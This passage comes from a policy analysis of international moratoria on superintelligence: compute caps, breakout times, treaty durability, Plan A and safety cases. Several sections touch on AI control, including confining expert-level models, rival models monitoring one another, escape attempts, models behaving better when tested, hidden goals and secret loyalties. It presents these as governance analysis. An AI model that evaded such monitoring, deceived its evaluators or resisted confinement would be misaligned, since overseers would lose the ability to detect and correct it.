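Limits on compute have been part of such proposals for several years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a moratorium on training above a compute threshold, using ideas from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

*A Narrow Path* divides the work into three phases. In the first, countries immediately adopt laws and create institutions meant to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, they build a lasting system of international oversight. In the third, researchers develop the science of AI that people can control. The 20 years are a target for how long the first measures should hold. A number makes it easier to judge whether the measures are strong enough and how much research might be done in that time. MIRI's draft gives no number and makes the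 end of the moratorium depend on the state of the science, so governments cannot tell in advance how long their commitment will last.

A national law can also be permanent in name, although a later legislature could repeal it. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States and pause advanced development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. According to the announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and the US would have to seek agreements to extend the ban abroad. The bill defines the forbidden systems by their abilities, such as surpassing human intelligence or resisting shutdown. This definition describes the danger more directly than a compute limit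 does, but a developer might discover that it had broken the law only after training the model.

A moratorium on chip production would limit hardware instead of regulating training. *We need a hardware moratorium now* proposes a full halt to making and selling new AI chips for training clusters. It argues that ideas and code spread freely and that data centres are easy to hide, but that chip factories are hard to hide. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute* goes further and proposes getting rid of existing chips and the factories too. It disagrees about data centres, arguing that they are hard to hide because they need so much power and cooling. Both papers can be right about data centres, since satellites can find the largest sites but miss small ones.

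Under a production ban, nobody would have to judge what a chip was being used for. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that governments could prevent new AI facilities with little effect on consumer hardware. But the ban would also block new chips for harmless work. Scher and colleagues propose it as a fallback in case tracking fails.

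### How better methods weaken the limit

How long a fixed limit on compute stays useful depends on how fast training methods improve. Let C₀ be the number of calculations needed to train a dangerous model today, and h the halving time, in which better methods cut that number in half. After a time t, the number needed is

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

Nobody knows C₀, but suppose for illustration that it is 10²⁶ and that h is 8 months. After ten years, 15 halvings would have reduced the number of calculations needed for training to about 3 × 10²¹. One advanced chip doing 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second could finish the training in about three months. If h were 4 years instead, the number needed would fall less than sixfold in ten years, and the same chip would take about 1,400 years.

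Estimates of h have become shorter. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three between 6 and 8 months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) traced how the training compute needed for a given test score fell across models from 2023 to 2025. One way of averaging the results gave a 16-fold fall each year, or a halving time of about three months, and another gave a 60-fold fall, or about two months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

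The table applies these rates to the illustrative 10²⁶. It shows how long it would take before training a dangerous model became legal under MIRI's ban, and then before a single chip was enough to train one.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time (h) | Falls to 10²⁴ | One chip needs three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-fold (MIRI's higher figure) | 2 months | 1.1 years | 2.5 years |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 3.6 months | 2 years | 4.5 years |
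| 3-fold (older estimates) | 7.6 months | 4.2 years | 9.5 years |
| 2-fold (low end of Epoch AI's interval) | 12 months | 6.6 years | 15 years |
| 1.2-fold (illustration) | 4 years | 27 years | 60 years |

At the faster rates, a moratorium that limited only compute would fail within a few years. However, the evidence for these rates is weak, because developers rarely publish how much compute they use and some models do better on tests than in real work. Epoch AI warns that fitting lines to so few models can produce absurd results, in one case a 30,000-fold fall in a year.

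The high figures also measure how fast others catch up with abilities that some model already has, which is easier than reaching new ones. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. A moratorium that let people use existing models would leave this method available, but the method would mostly reduce the compute needed for existing abilities. How dangerous that is depends on how capable the best models are when the moratorium begins.

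### Whether a compute limit slows research too

A moratorium might itself lengthen h, since researchers need compute to test ideas and the gains from a new idea may depend on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the compute that a typical notable model used in 2023, they attribute 88% of the gains they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. The benefits of both changes grow with scale.

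An earlier study had estimated that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues think the gain could have been only about 20-fold for someone limited to very small training runs. If so, much of the apparent progress in methods came from building larger models, and a limit on size would slow that progress. However, their largest experimental model had only 29 million parameters, so they had to extrapolate across several orders of magnitude.

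*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), which Scher cites for the number of innovations that needed fewer than eight H100s, is less encouraging. A quarter of the 36 innovations it lists took very little computation to develop, and Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically. The list omits failed experiments and the later work of showing that an idea holds up at scale, so it understates how much compute research uses.

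The two findings are compatible because Barnett counts inventions, while Gundlach and colleagues measure how much they help. For example, the transformer's inventors used a single machine with eight chips, but the design's advantage over older ones grew as developers built larger models. Under a moratorium, someone could invent the transformer's successor on a legal cluster and see only a modest improvement. That would delay progress while the rules held, but whoever first broke them could use the same idea in a larger model, where it might help much more.

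A moratorium that banned new algorithms but ignored training data would miss a large part of the problem. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports small experiments in which improvements in data since 2019 mattered much more than improvements in the models, though it is unclear how far those gains depend on scale. MIRI's approved list also covers data selection and generation.

This is the main argument for restricting research. If a ban cut research effort to a tenth, as Scher considers possible, and progress slowed in proportion, a halving time of 8 months would lengthen to almost seven years. The moratorium could then last decades without restricting ordinary computers. However, progress would probably not slow so evenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone was equivalent to about two years of normal progress, and another such advance could come with little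 warning.

Without restrictions on research, regulators would have to keep lowering the compute limits. If the compute needed to train a dangerous model fell threefold a year, the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years. After that, authorities would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that they could, and also consider it morally undesirable. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects compute limits to become unworkable at about the time one consumer graphics card can train a dangerous model.

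### Breakout time

In arms control, breakout time is how long a party that breaks an agreement would need to complete the forbidden work. In the Iran nuclear deal of 2015, it meant the time Iran would need to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. The negotiators wanted to lengthen that from two or three months to at least a year, so that other governments could respond.

For AI, a simple version divides the number of calculations needed by the combined speed of all the chips a government could seize. The table is again based on an assumed speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second for each chip.

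| Calculations needed | With 10,000 chips | With 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 9.5 months | 29 days |
| 10²⁵ | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁴ | 3 days | 7 hours |

The real times would be longer, because the government would also have to prepare the training run and might fail at first. But with 100,000 chips, a country could still finish long before its 12-month notice period for withdrawal ended. This is why MIRI's draft requires a departing member to give up its chips during that period. A government that decided to cheat would presumably skip the notice, expel the inspectors and start training at once.

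A moratorium on chip production would lengthen breakout time as old chips wore out. If 15% of the remaining chips failed each year, about a fifth would be left after ten years. But research could also reduce the compute needed for a dangerous model. If that amount halved every 4 years, it would fall almost sixfold over the decade, roughly offsetting the loss of chips, so breakout time would hardly change. If it halved every 8 months, it would fall more than 30,000-fold, and a breakout time of 29 days would shrink on paper to a few minutes. A halt to chip production therefore works over decades only if research slows as well.

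Destroying the chips and factories would give other governments much more time. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They still prefer monitoring because existing AI is useful, and because they expect governments to act firmly against anyone who breaks the rules. Under monitoring, governments would have days or weeks to notice a breakout, agree on what they have seen and stop it.

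### How long agreements last

Inspectors repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the main limits of the nuclear deal. The United States still withdrew in May 2018, less than two and a half years after the deal took effect, because a new president considered the terms too weak. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, and by early 2023 an American official estimated that it could produce enough fissile material for one bomb in about 12 days. In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

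The Iran nuclear deal failed because of a change of government, which better inspections could not have prevented. Iran also kept what it had learned about building faster centrifuges. AI researchers would likewise keep whatever they learned during a moratorium, so the next breakout would start from a more advanced position.

The treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted much longer.

| Agreement | In force | How it ended |
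|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1988–2019 | The US withdrew, accusing Russia of violations |
| START I | 1994–2009 | It expired |
| New START | 2011–2026 | It expired, three years after Russia had suspended its participation |

Barnett cites the START treaties as evidence that rivals who deeply distrust each other can accept intrusive checks. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years of START I, and each side shared data from its missile tests. But verification can lapse while a treaty is still in force. New START's on-site inspections stopped in March 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed, so for almost six years each side relied mainly on satellites and other intelligence. Relying on satellites may be tolerable for missile silos, which they can count, but it would be far more dangerous for data centres, where forbidden work looks much the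 same from outside as permitted work.

All of these treaties eventually ended, and a moratorium of several decades would have to outlast most of them. If an agreement had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have only a 36% chance of surviving the 20 years that *A Narrow Path* aims for. For an 80% chance of surviving that long, the yearly risk would have to be about 1%.

The consequences of a collapse depend on how fast research advanced while the moratorium held. After 15 years, the life of each START treaty in the table, a dangerous model would need about 13 times less compute if h had been 4 years, but almost 6 million times less if it had been 8 months. A moratorium that collapsed in the first case would still have gained time, but in the second, a great many people could become able to build a dangerous model at once.

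Success could also weaken support for the moratorium. After ten years without an AI disaster, voters might conclude that the danger had been exaggerated, as it had been with recombinant DNA. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restrictions and notes that one apparently funded an AI-generated news site that attacked critics. A war between the United States and China would probably end cooperation.

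*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* points to the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that gave up nuclear weapons could have nuclear power. MIRI's draft similarly offers members continued access to AI chips. However, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it. Many people consider the treaty a success because so few countries have nuclear weapons, but it would count as a failure by the standard of MIRI's draft, which treats a single superintelligence as a threat to everyone.

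### Surveillance and state power

Critics of a moratorium can argue that it would give governments the powers of a police state indefinitely. Governments would register chips, station inspectors in private companies, question scientists and track where they work. They would punish people for publishing or teaching certain mathematics. As AI methods improved, they would have to watch more people as well as more computers. The leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, but millions of people know the basics. Officials would also have a permanent reason to keep their evidence secret, since explaining why a piece of research is dangerous might help someone repeat it.

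Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse these powers but argue that governments already have many of them. Since 1946, US law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone creates it, and inspectors work permanently in American nuclear plants. To limit abuse, Scher and colleagues propose narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries. Home computers would never need monitoring if the research ban worked.

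But nuclear secrecy affects a small field, while AI research overlaps with statistics, software and much of modern science. No US court has settled whether the government can classify ideas that private citizens develop on their own. The safeguards also depend on courts and a press that can challenge officials, and Chinese authorities would be questioning researchers under the same agreement without those checks.

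Power among countries would also become more concentrated. Two governments would set the limits, approve large training runs, judge violations and change the agreement, and everyone else would have to accept the result or risk an attack. The freeze would favour companies that already owned the best models, because no newcomer could legally train a rival from scratch. If the United States or China bombed a data centre unjustly, it could presumably veto any Council statement saying so.

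The drafters reply that the alternative is worse. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. Two rival governments that have to agree at least check each other, and the Council could admit more members.

This comparison is most convincing to readers who expect someone to build and control a superintelligence soon. MIRI thinks control is unlikely, so its main reason for accepting the concentration of power has to be the risk of extinction. Readers who expect neither a controlled superintelligence nor extinction would be accepting new state powers to prevent something they do not believe will happen. The draft also does not say what smaller countries could do if the United States and China used the agreement to protect their own advantage.

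### Lost benefits

About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence were safe and could prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by ten years would lead to about 60 million more deaths, mostly of people who are old or ill now. Poor countries would also wait longer for growth and better medicine.

Sixty million is about 0.75% of the people alive, so if only their lives count, the ten-year delay is worthwhile when it reduces the chance of extinction by more than roughly 0.75 percentage points. If superintelligence could prevent half of all deaths and the delay lasted 20 years, the threshold would rise to 7.5 points. Someone who puts the total risk of extinction at 1% could accept the first delay but not the second, while someone who puts it at 50% could accept both, provided the moratorium removed a good part of the risk.

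Existing models and specialised medical AI would save some of these lives during a moratorium, which lowers the threshold. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* finds the case for restraint quite strong despite the harms of delay, particularly for building the ability to stop. However, this judgement applies to idealised forms of restraint. A real moratorium would sometimes ban harmless work and miss dangerous work.

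It is also unclear how much specialised systems alone could benefit medicine. The draft permits AI for drug discovery as long as it does not advance general abilities, but a system that can read papers, plan experiments and write software is useful to biologists largely because its abilities are general. If the most valuable medical tools were general-purpose models, the exemptions would protect much less of AI's benefit to medicine than the drafters expect.

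### Secret projects

A moratorium increases the reward for secret development, because even a slow project could take the lead once open development has stopped. The most cautious countries would unintentionally do the most to help such a project by halting their own work. Governments that expect a ban also have a reason to hide chips beforehand. The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme for years while party to the treaty that banned biological weapons. A future AI project might need far fewer people and buildings than that programme did, which could make it easier to hide.

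Suspicion that a government has a secret programme could be enough to destroy the agreement. A government without one cannot easily prove it, because it would have to open its military data centres and classified research to a rival. Barnett thinks this problem could be as hard as inspecting hardware, whether or not such programmes exist.

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that no government that understood the threat would want to cheat, since superintelligence would kill its own people too. It notes that even North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons. But North Korea did build them, in defiance of international law, and a moratorium has to stop superintelligence from being built. The argument also holds only if every capable government believes it could not control a superintelligence. A leader who thought the country's own scientists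 had solved that problem would have a strong incentive to build one.

Cheating also faces practical obstacles. Only hundreds of people may be critical to the most advanced work, and other governments would probably notice if many of them disappeared into a secret laboratory. MIRI's draft would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. The threat of attack might deter a government that was still tempted to cheat. AI systems that can do the research would weaken the first two obstacles, because a secret project would need fewer people who could be missed or become whistleblowers. The threat of attack is least credible against a state with nuclear weapons, which could respond to an airstrike on a data centre by going to war.

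If the obstacles together leave a 1% chance each year that a secret project succeeds, the chance over 20 years is about 18%. People who expect a race to end in disaster would still prefer that risk, but people who think careful open development is safer would not. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders may have to weigh the risk of a covert project against abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A government in that position might have only intelligence reports to guide it, and if it chose to race, its rivals would have good reason to do the same.

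## When and how development would resume

MIRI's draft treaty has no end date. Barnett and Scher would keep the moratorium until there is justified confidence that advanced AI will not cause a catastrophe. Under Plan A in *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China stop development for about six months, negotiate, and then resume slowly, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040.

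In Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the deal. The AI Futures Project calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. The American government makes good decisions throughout, while other governments pursue their own interests and cheat when it suits them.

### Plan A step by step

The two governments reach their deal in 2029. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that China might accept because its leaders have much the same fears as American ones and are losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. The two sides take joint control of new chips, trace the existing ones and move them to data centres that both can inspect. They also ban AI research that needs a lot of compute for about six months, according to the *AI 2040 Transparency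 Plan*.

Training then restarts under two rules. No model may exceed a ceiling on capabilities, which both governments raise at the same rate. Companies must also publish their algorithms and let outsiders use and study their models, a policy called total research transparency. *Total research transparency would be nice* argues that this would make safety rules much easier to write and enforce, because anyone could read a company's training code and repeat its experiments. Companies still keep their model weights secret, because otherwise a secret project could use them to speed up its own research, and terrorists could strip out the safeguards.

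| Date in the scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The US and China agree, count their chips and stop large-scale research for about six months |
| 2030–2033 | Training resumes under the shared ceiling, and the world's stock of AI compute grows about 100-fold |
| Mid-2030s | Development stops at models about as capable as the best human experts |
| Mid-2030s to 2040 | These models work on alignment and most other problems |
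| 2040 | People hand some powers to AI systems they trust, and superintelligence follows |

The second stop, in the mid-2030s, is the most important part of the plan. It relies on control, which means confining the expert-level models so well that they could not do serious harm even if they tried. It does not depend on the models sharing human goals. The data centres' outside connections are so slow that copying the weights out would take decades. Models from rival companies monitor one another and report anything suspicious to people, and testers keep trying to break the security. Alexander concedes that these measures would not contain a superintelligence.

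By about 2040, the researchers are very confident that they can trust the models. They give AI systems the final say over things like nuclear weapons, so that no leader can break the deal or start a war, while people continue to make policy. Alexander thinks the danger of going slowly is then mostly over, and that if the AI systems want until 2100 to prepare for superintelligence, people should give them that time.

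This is a slowdown only compared with the authors' other forecasts. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes an economy that roughly doubles every year and in which only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. The US government supports everyone else with a dividend that rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thinks these projections are too optimistic but that the plan would still work with much slower growth. Slower growth would probably make the plan less popular, though, since the dividend is a large part of what voters get in return for the restrictions.

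### Destroying the compute

If the deal collapsed in 2035, both countries would have far more chips than when they signed it. The proposal would therefore let each side destroy the other's chips. China would build its new data centres in Canada, within easy reach of American forces, and the United States would build its new ones in Mongolia. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival government to keep running. If China caught the United States cheating, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the data centres in Mongolia. If the deal simply lapsed, each government would rather destroy its own chips than let the other seize them. The arrangement is called mutually assured compute destruction, after mutually assured destruction, the doctrine that nuclear powers will not attack one another because neither would survive.

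Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than countries with their own interests. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would also bargain over their part in the chip supply. In the scenario, the host countries receive money, jobs and a share of the new economy. Mowshowitz quotes a reader who cannot imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres on the grounds that their country is a soft target. Mowshowitz does not think this problem is especially hard if the terms are good enough.

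### The case against a decades-long halt

The paper calls a complete stop Plan S, for "shut it all down". It presents Plan S as a serious option but argues for Plan A instead, for three main reasons: treaties end, secret projects gain ground over time, and more capable models are useful for safety research.

One author estimates a roughly 35–40% chance, with wide error bars, that an international deal would dissolve or lose much of its effect within five years. If the risk stayed constant, the deal would have about a 39% chance of still working after ten years and 15% after twenty. Both numbers may be too low, since an agreement that survives its first crises could become sturdier.

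However, Plan A also needs its deal to last about eleven years, and on these figures the deal would more likely than not collapse before then. How long treaties last is therefore a reason to finish quickly, but it favours Plan A over Plan S only if a collapse under Plan A would leave the world better off than one under Plan S. Five years into Plan S, governments would have old models, a limited number of chips and whatever people had learned without better AI. Five years into Plan A, they would have models as good as top experts, more than 100 times as much compute, everyone's published algorithms and much more safety research. The authors think the research is worth the added danger. They also suspect that capable AI would make the deal more stable, for example by improving verification, though they admit it could make it less stable.

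The argument from secret projects is stronger against a long halt. Plan A estimates that inspectors would miss about 1.5% of existing chips, and that a government using them for a secret military project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. A 30-year halt might give it enough time. Under Plan A, the open projects would begin with about 66 times as much compute as the secret one. If their compute grew 100-fold by 2033 and the secret project's did not grow, they would have about 6,600 times as much.

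But a secret project needs ideas as well as chips, and Plan A would publish the ideas everyone else finds. A moratorium that banned the research would leave the project to find them alone. One critic of the scenario wants such a ban, with Chinese officials stationed in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. Another reader pointed out that if the laboratories discovered an extremely efficient algorithm under this arrangement, both governments would know it and each could run it in secret. According to a reply to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, sudden advances that work with far less compute than the leading models use have been rare. Publishing is an acceptable risk if they remain rare, but it could be the plan's worst mistake if they don't.

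Whether more capable models would help with safety is the hardest of the three to test. The hoped-for benefits are tens of billions of researcher-years of alignment work and the chance to study models close to the dangerous level. Mowshowitz quotes Nate Soares, of MIRI, who expects people working with AI on alignment to converge on wrong answers. Soares thinks that probably nobody can safely reach superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people would push ahead anyway. Other critics say the tasks today's models are good at are not the ones holding alignment research back.

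Expert-level models would probably speed up some safety research a great deal, but perhaps not the research people would need to decide when to build superintelligence. An AI system that nobody trusts can still propose a useful way to detect deception, because people can test the method on models with known flaws. It is harder to check an argument that some design will stay safe when it is much smarter than its makers, and a misaligned system would have a reason to make a bad argument look good. METR had a small version of this problem when it used an OpenAI model to read the records of the Hugging Face attack and could not rule out that the model had misled it.

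In a discussion with the AI Futures Project, one reader proposed a long halt, lasting until technology could make people more intelligent, so that wiser people could decide what to do about AI. One of the scenario's authors replied that this was only one of several ways to prepare, and that greatly raising everyone's intelligence was very unlikely even within 60 years.

### When Plan A's authors would prefer a halt

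The authors say that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". They would prefer it if they thought the deal was stable, and if training more capable models early on did little for safety or created risks that outweighed the safety benefit. Even with a very stable deal, they would want superintelligence within about 30 to 100 years, because pandemics, nuclear war and secret projects would remain dangerous in the meantime.

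Development would also resume under the preferred version of Plan S. Governments would stop improving AI for at least three to five years, plan the next steps, and then proceed much more slowly than in Plan A. The immediate disagreement is therefore over whether to stop for about six months or for several years. Governments could start either plan by counting the chips and halting training, and choose between the plans later.

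The longer stop, Plan S, has the advantage of being simpler, because officials have to enforce only one rule, that nobody trains a more capable model. Plan A requires them to judge safety arguments from dozens of companies year after year, under a strong expectation that the capability ceiling will keep rising. One sympathetic critic thinks Plan A makes sense only if governments are surprisingly good at making those judgements.

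Soares sees Plan A as a possible route to Plan S. If Plan A produced clear evidence that alignment was not working, world leaders might decide to stop. But by then AI would be producing most of the world's wealth and funding most people's incomes, so a government that found it hard to stop in 2029 would find it much harder in 2035.

### Dry tinder

Plan A holds back software while allowing hardware to grow. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with huge wooden structures from which to study it. If the deal collapsed, companies could immediately turn all the new chips to AI research.

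Davidson's estimate starts from the authors' figures. In their scenario, compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. They estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster.

| Year of collapse | Growth in compute | Speed-up | An explosion that would have taken a year now takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | None | None | A year |
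| 2033 | 100-fold | 5 × 5 = 25 times | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000-fold | 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 times | Less than a day |

Unused ideas would add to the problem. Companies would publish algorithms that the governments considered too dangerous to use, and whoever broke the deal could use them all immediately. A government that suspected its rival of planning this would be tempted to break the deal first.

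The last row of the table is hard to believe. A reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* replied that compute is not the only input to research and that some steps take time however many chips are available. If a year's progress requires 20 sequential experiments that each take at least two days, it will take at least 40 days even with unlimited compute. But 40 days would still give governments very little time to react.

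*Plan A by AI 2040* also questions whether the speed of an intelligence explosion is a major cause of the risk. How much people know about alignment when the explosion begins may matter more. If researchers had learned how to make AI safe during the years under the deal, a fast explosion in 2037 might be less dangerous than a slow one in 2030. This argument depends on the quality of the research, and people in a sudden race might not stop to apply it.

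How much the tinder matters also depends on how dangerous the race would have been without the deal. Suppose the deal has a 60% chance of collapsing. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 75% from racing and 5% from a completed Plan A should prefer Plan A even if a collapse were certain to end in catastrophe, because the total risk would be 62%. Someone who puts those risks at 10% and 2% should reject Plan A if the tinder would raise the risk after a collapse above about 15%. Davidson makes the same point in general terms and still sympathises with the plan overall.

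The threat to destroy the data centres is meant to prevent an intelligence explosion, but Davidson doubts that governments would carry it out. They would have to detect cheating and strike very quickly, because within days the cheat could complete an intelligence explosion, copy its weights elsewhere or defend the site. Fear of retaliation, which deters nuclear attacks, would here also discourage governments from punishing a cheat, since China would lose its own data centres if it destroyed America's. It would also lose factories and robots, which the plan places within the rival's reach to prevent a quick recovery, and which would by then make up most of the economy.

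China would have a further reason to hesitate, because destroying all chips except the older ones in storage would cut its compute from roughly half of America's to a tenth. By 2040 the United States would hold about 35% of the world's compute and China 20%, but the United States would have ten times as many chips in storage. Davidson suggests letting reliable AI systems order the strikes without human approval. But governments would have to trust AI with a decision to bomb another country's property before they had finished determining whether it was trustworthy.

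Davidson leans towards the opposite plan of freezing the number of chips and letting software improve slowly. Fewer chips would then be available to fuel a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Governments could always add chips later, but would be very reluctant to destroy existing ones. The main drawback is that better software may be harder to supervise. A very large model can reason in text that people can read, while a smaller, more efficient one might reason in numbers that people cannot interpret. Better software could also leak to secret projects, whereas a stock of chips could not.

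*Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* presents this change as an option, saying that a version limiting compute would address the objection and be easier to enforce. Someone who worked on the scenario guesses that heavy restrictions on the supply of chips could by themselves gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Davidson's argument is therefore a stronger objection to building data centres during the deal than to resuming development slowly. Governments could accept it without giving up the rest of Plan A.

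Davidson also worries that China would still enter a renewed race in a much stronger position, because Plan A publishes American algorithms and lets China nearly catch up in compute. This may persuade China to sign, but it is also a good reason for American officials to refuse.

### What could count as justified confidence

Both plans eventually require someone to decide that a more capable model is safe enough to build. In most industries with serious hazards, the developer has to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system will not cause unacceptable harm. The evidence an AI developer needs depends on whether people could recover from a mistake.

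Tests may be enough for a model that people can confine. Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that a model tries to escape in fewer than one task in 10,000. About 30,000 tests without an escape attempt would give that confidence, provided that the tests were a fair sample of real use. If the model then performed a billion tasks a year, it could still make up to 100,000 attempts, so the regulator would also need evidence that security measures could withstand those attempts. The tests would be weak evidence if the model could recognise them and behave better than usual.

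The first failure of a superintelligent system could leave no chance to correct it. Nobody can run 30,000 trials of such a system beforehand, and success with weaker systems does not show that a stronger one will behave in the same way. Researchers would need to understand why a model has its goals well enough to predict what it would do in new situations. They could test their methods on models that colleagues had secretly trained to have a harmful goal. If they found the goal in each of 50 such models, they could be 95% confident that their methods would find at least 94% of goals of that kind. This result might not apply to a goal that arose by accident in a much more capable model.

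In Alexander's best case, researchers would replace today's models with more mathematical systems and prove that they are aligned, or at least that they accept correction. A proof would be much stronger evidence than any number of tests. But it would cover only the properties researchers had defined, and nobody has yet defined "does what people want" precisely enough for a proof.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, sets two conditions for lifting a ban on developing superintelligence. Scientists must broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and there must be "strong public buy-in". Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI.

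Unlike MIRI's condition, the Statement gives the public a formal role. Voters can decide how much risk they will accept for the benefits, which is not a scientific question, even though they cannot judge a proof about neural networks. The Statement doesn't specify how to measure consensus or buy-in. A survey of AI company employees could produce a different consensus from one of computer scientists in general, and buy-in might mean a poll, a vote in parliament or agreement among many countries. The Statement also covers only superintelligence, so Plan A could comply with it until nearly 2040, whereas MIRI's draft would stop development long before then.

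The people who judge whether the evidence supports resuming development should not be those who would benefit from resuming. This conflict of interest arose in 2013, when influenza researchers ended their own pause. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that a risk-monitoring team, separate from the people who manage the risks, estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint in development. It also recommends planning in detail beforehand what to do if the team finds an unacceptable risk.

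The more safety cases judges review, the more likely they are to approve a dangerous model by mistake, even if they are honest. Suppose companies submit 20 safety cases a year, and each carries a 1% chance that the judges approve a dangerous model. After five years, the chance of at least one such approval is 63%. Judges could reduce this risk by refusing to reconsider a rejected case without new evidence. They could also require developers to predict a model's behaviour before training it, and stop the programme if the predictions are wrong. It would help to settle these rules during the pause, before any company has a finished model and investors waiting for it.

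The default also affects what happens when the evidence is unclear. MIRI's draft leads to delay, because the United States and China would both have to agree to raise the limits, and either could keep them in place by doing nothing. Under Plan A the ceiling is supposed to rise unless a cautious official can explain why it should not, so development continues.

### One project instead of many

Some proposals would resume development in a single international project and ban it everywhere else. The best-known version is the Multinational AGI Consortium, proposed in 2023. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* builds on that idea by proposing an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources. The organization's first procedures would follow those of the European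 Coal and Steel Community, through which France, West Germany and four neighbours put their coal and steel under a common authority after the Second World War. Member states would also deter one another from breaking away by threatening to disable rival AI projects.

A single project would not have to race anyone, and its members could stop it with one decision. It would also train fewer advanced models. If 30 companies each trained five generations of models, and each model had a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, the total risk would be about 14%, compared with 0.5% for one project training five generations. The real difference would be smaller, because companies that share their research would learn from one another's mistakes, and because models trained in similar ways tend to share faults.

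The drawback of an international project is that whoever controls it could control everything else. The AI Futures Project wants dozens of companies in several countries at the frontier mainly to prevent this. Several governments would watch an international project, but its staff might still train a model to be secretly loyal to the staff, and no competitor would be able to notice. The project could adopt Plan A's transparency rule and let outside scientists read its code and test its models. That would reduce the danger of secret loyalties, but it would also give the project's methods to anyone with hidden chips.

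| Proposal | What has to wait | Condition for going on | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Nearly all large-scale training | Justified confidence that advanced AI will not cause a catastrophe | The US and China, by consensus |
| Plan A | Each step up in capability, then superintelligence | Good control at first, then very high confidence in alignment | The US and China jointly, with public research |
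| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Superintelligence only | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | Not specified |
| Single international project | All advanced development outside the project | The project's own checkpoints | The member governments |

All of these depend on governments agreeing to restrict AI. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) wants AI companies that take alignment seriously to prepare in case governments never do. The companies would agree among themselves to pause for as long as their joint lead over less careful rivals lasted, and use that time for alignment research with their most advanced models. Alexander calls this plan dangerous but cannot think of a better one if there is no global pause in time.

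### The human cost of delay

A long wait may also lead to deaths that safe superintelligence would have prevented. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. Everyone alive today will die of old age or something else without a radical advance in medicine.

In the simplest version of the argument, people have about 40 years left on average. With superintelligent medicine they might live for about 1,400 years, the average lifespan if everyone kept the low death rate of a healthy young adult in a rich country. If p is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it raises the average number of years that people have left whenever

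(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

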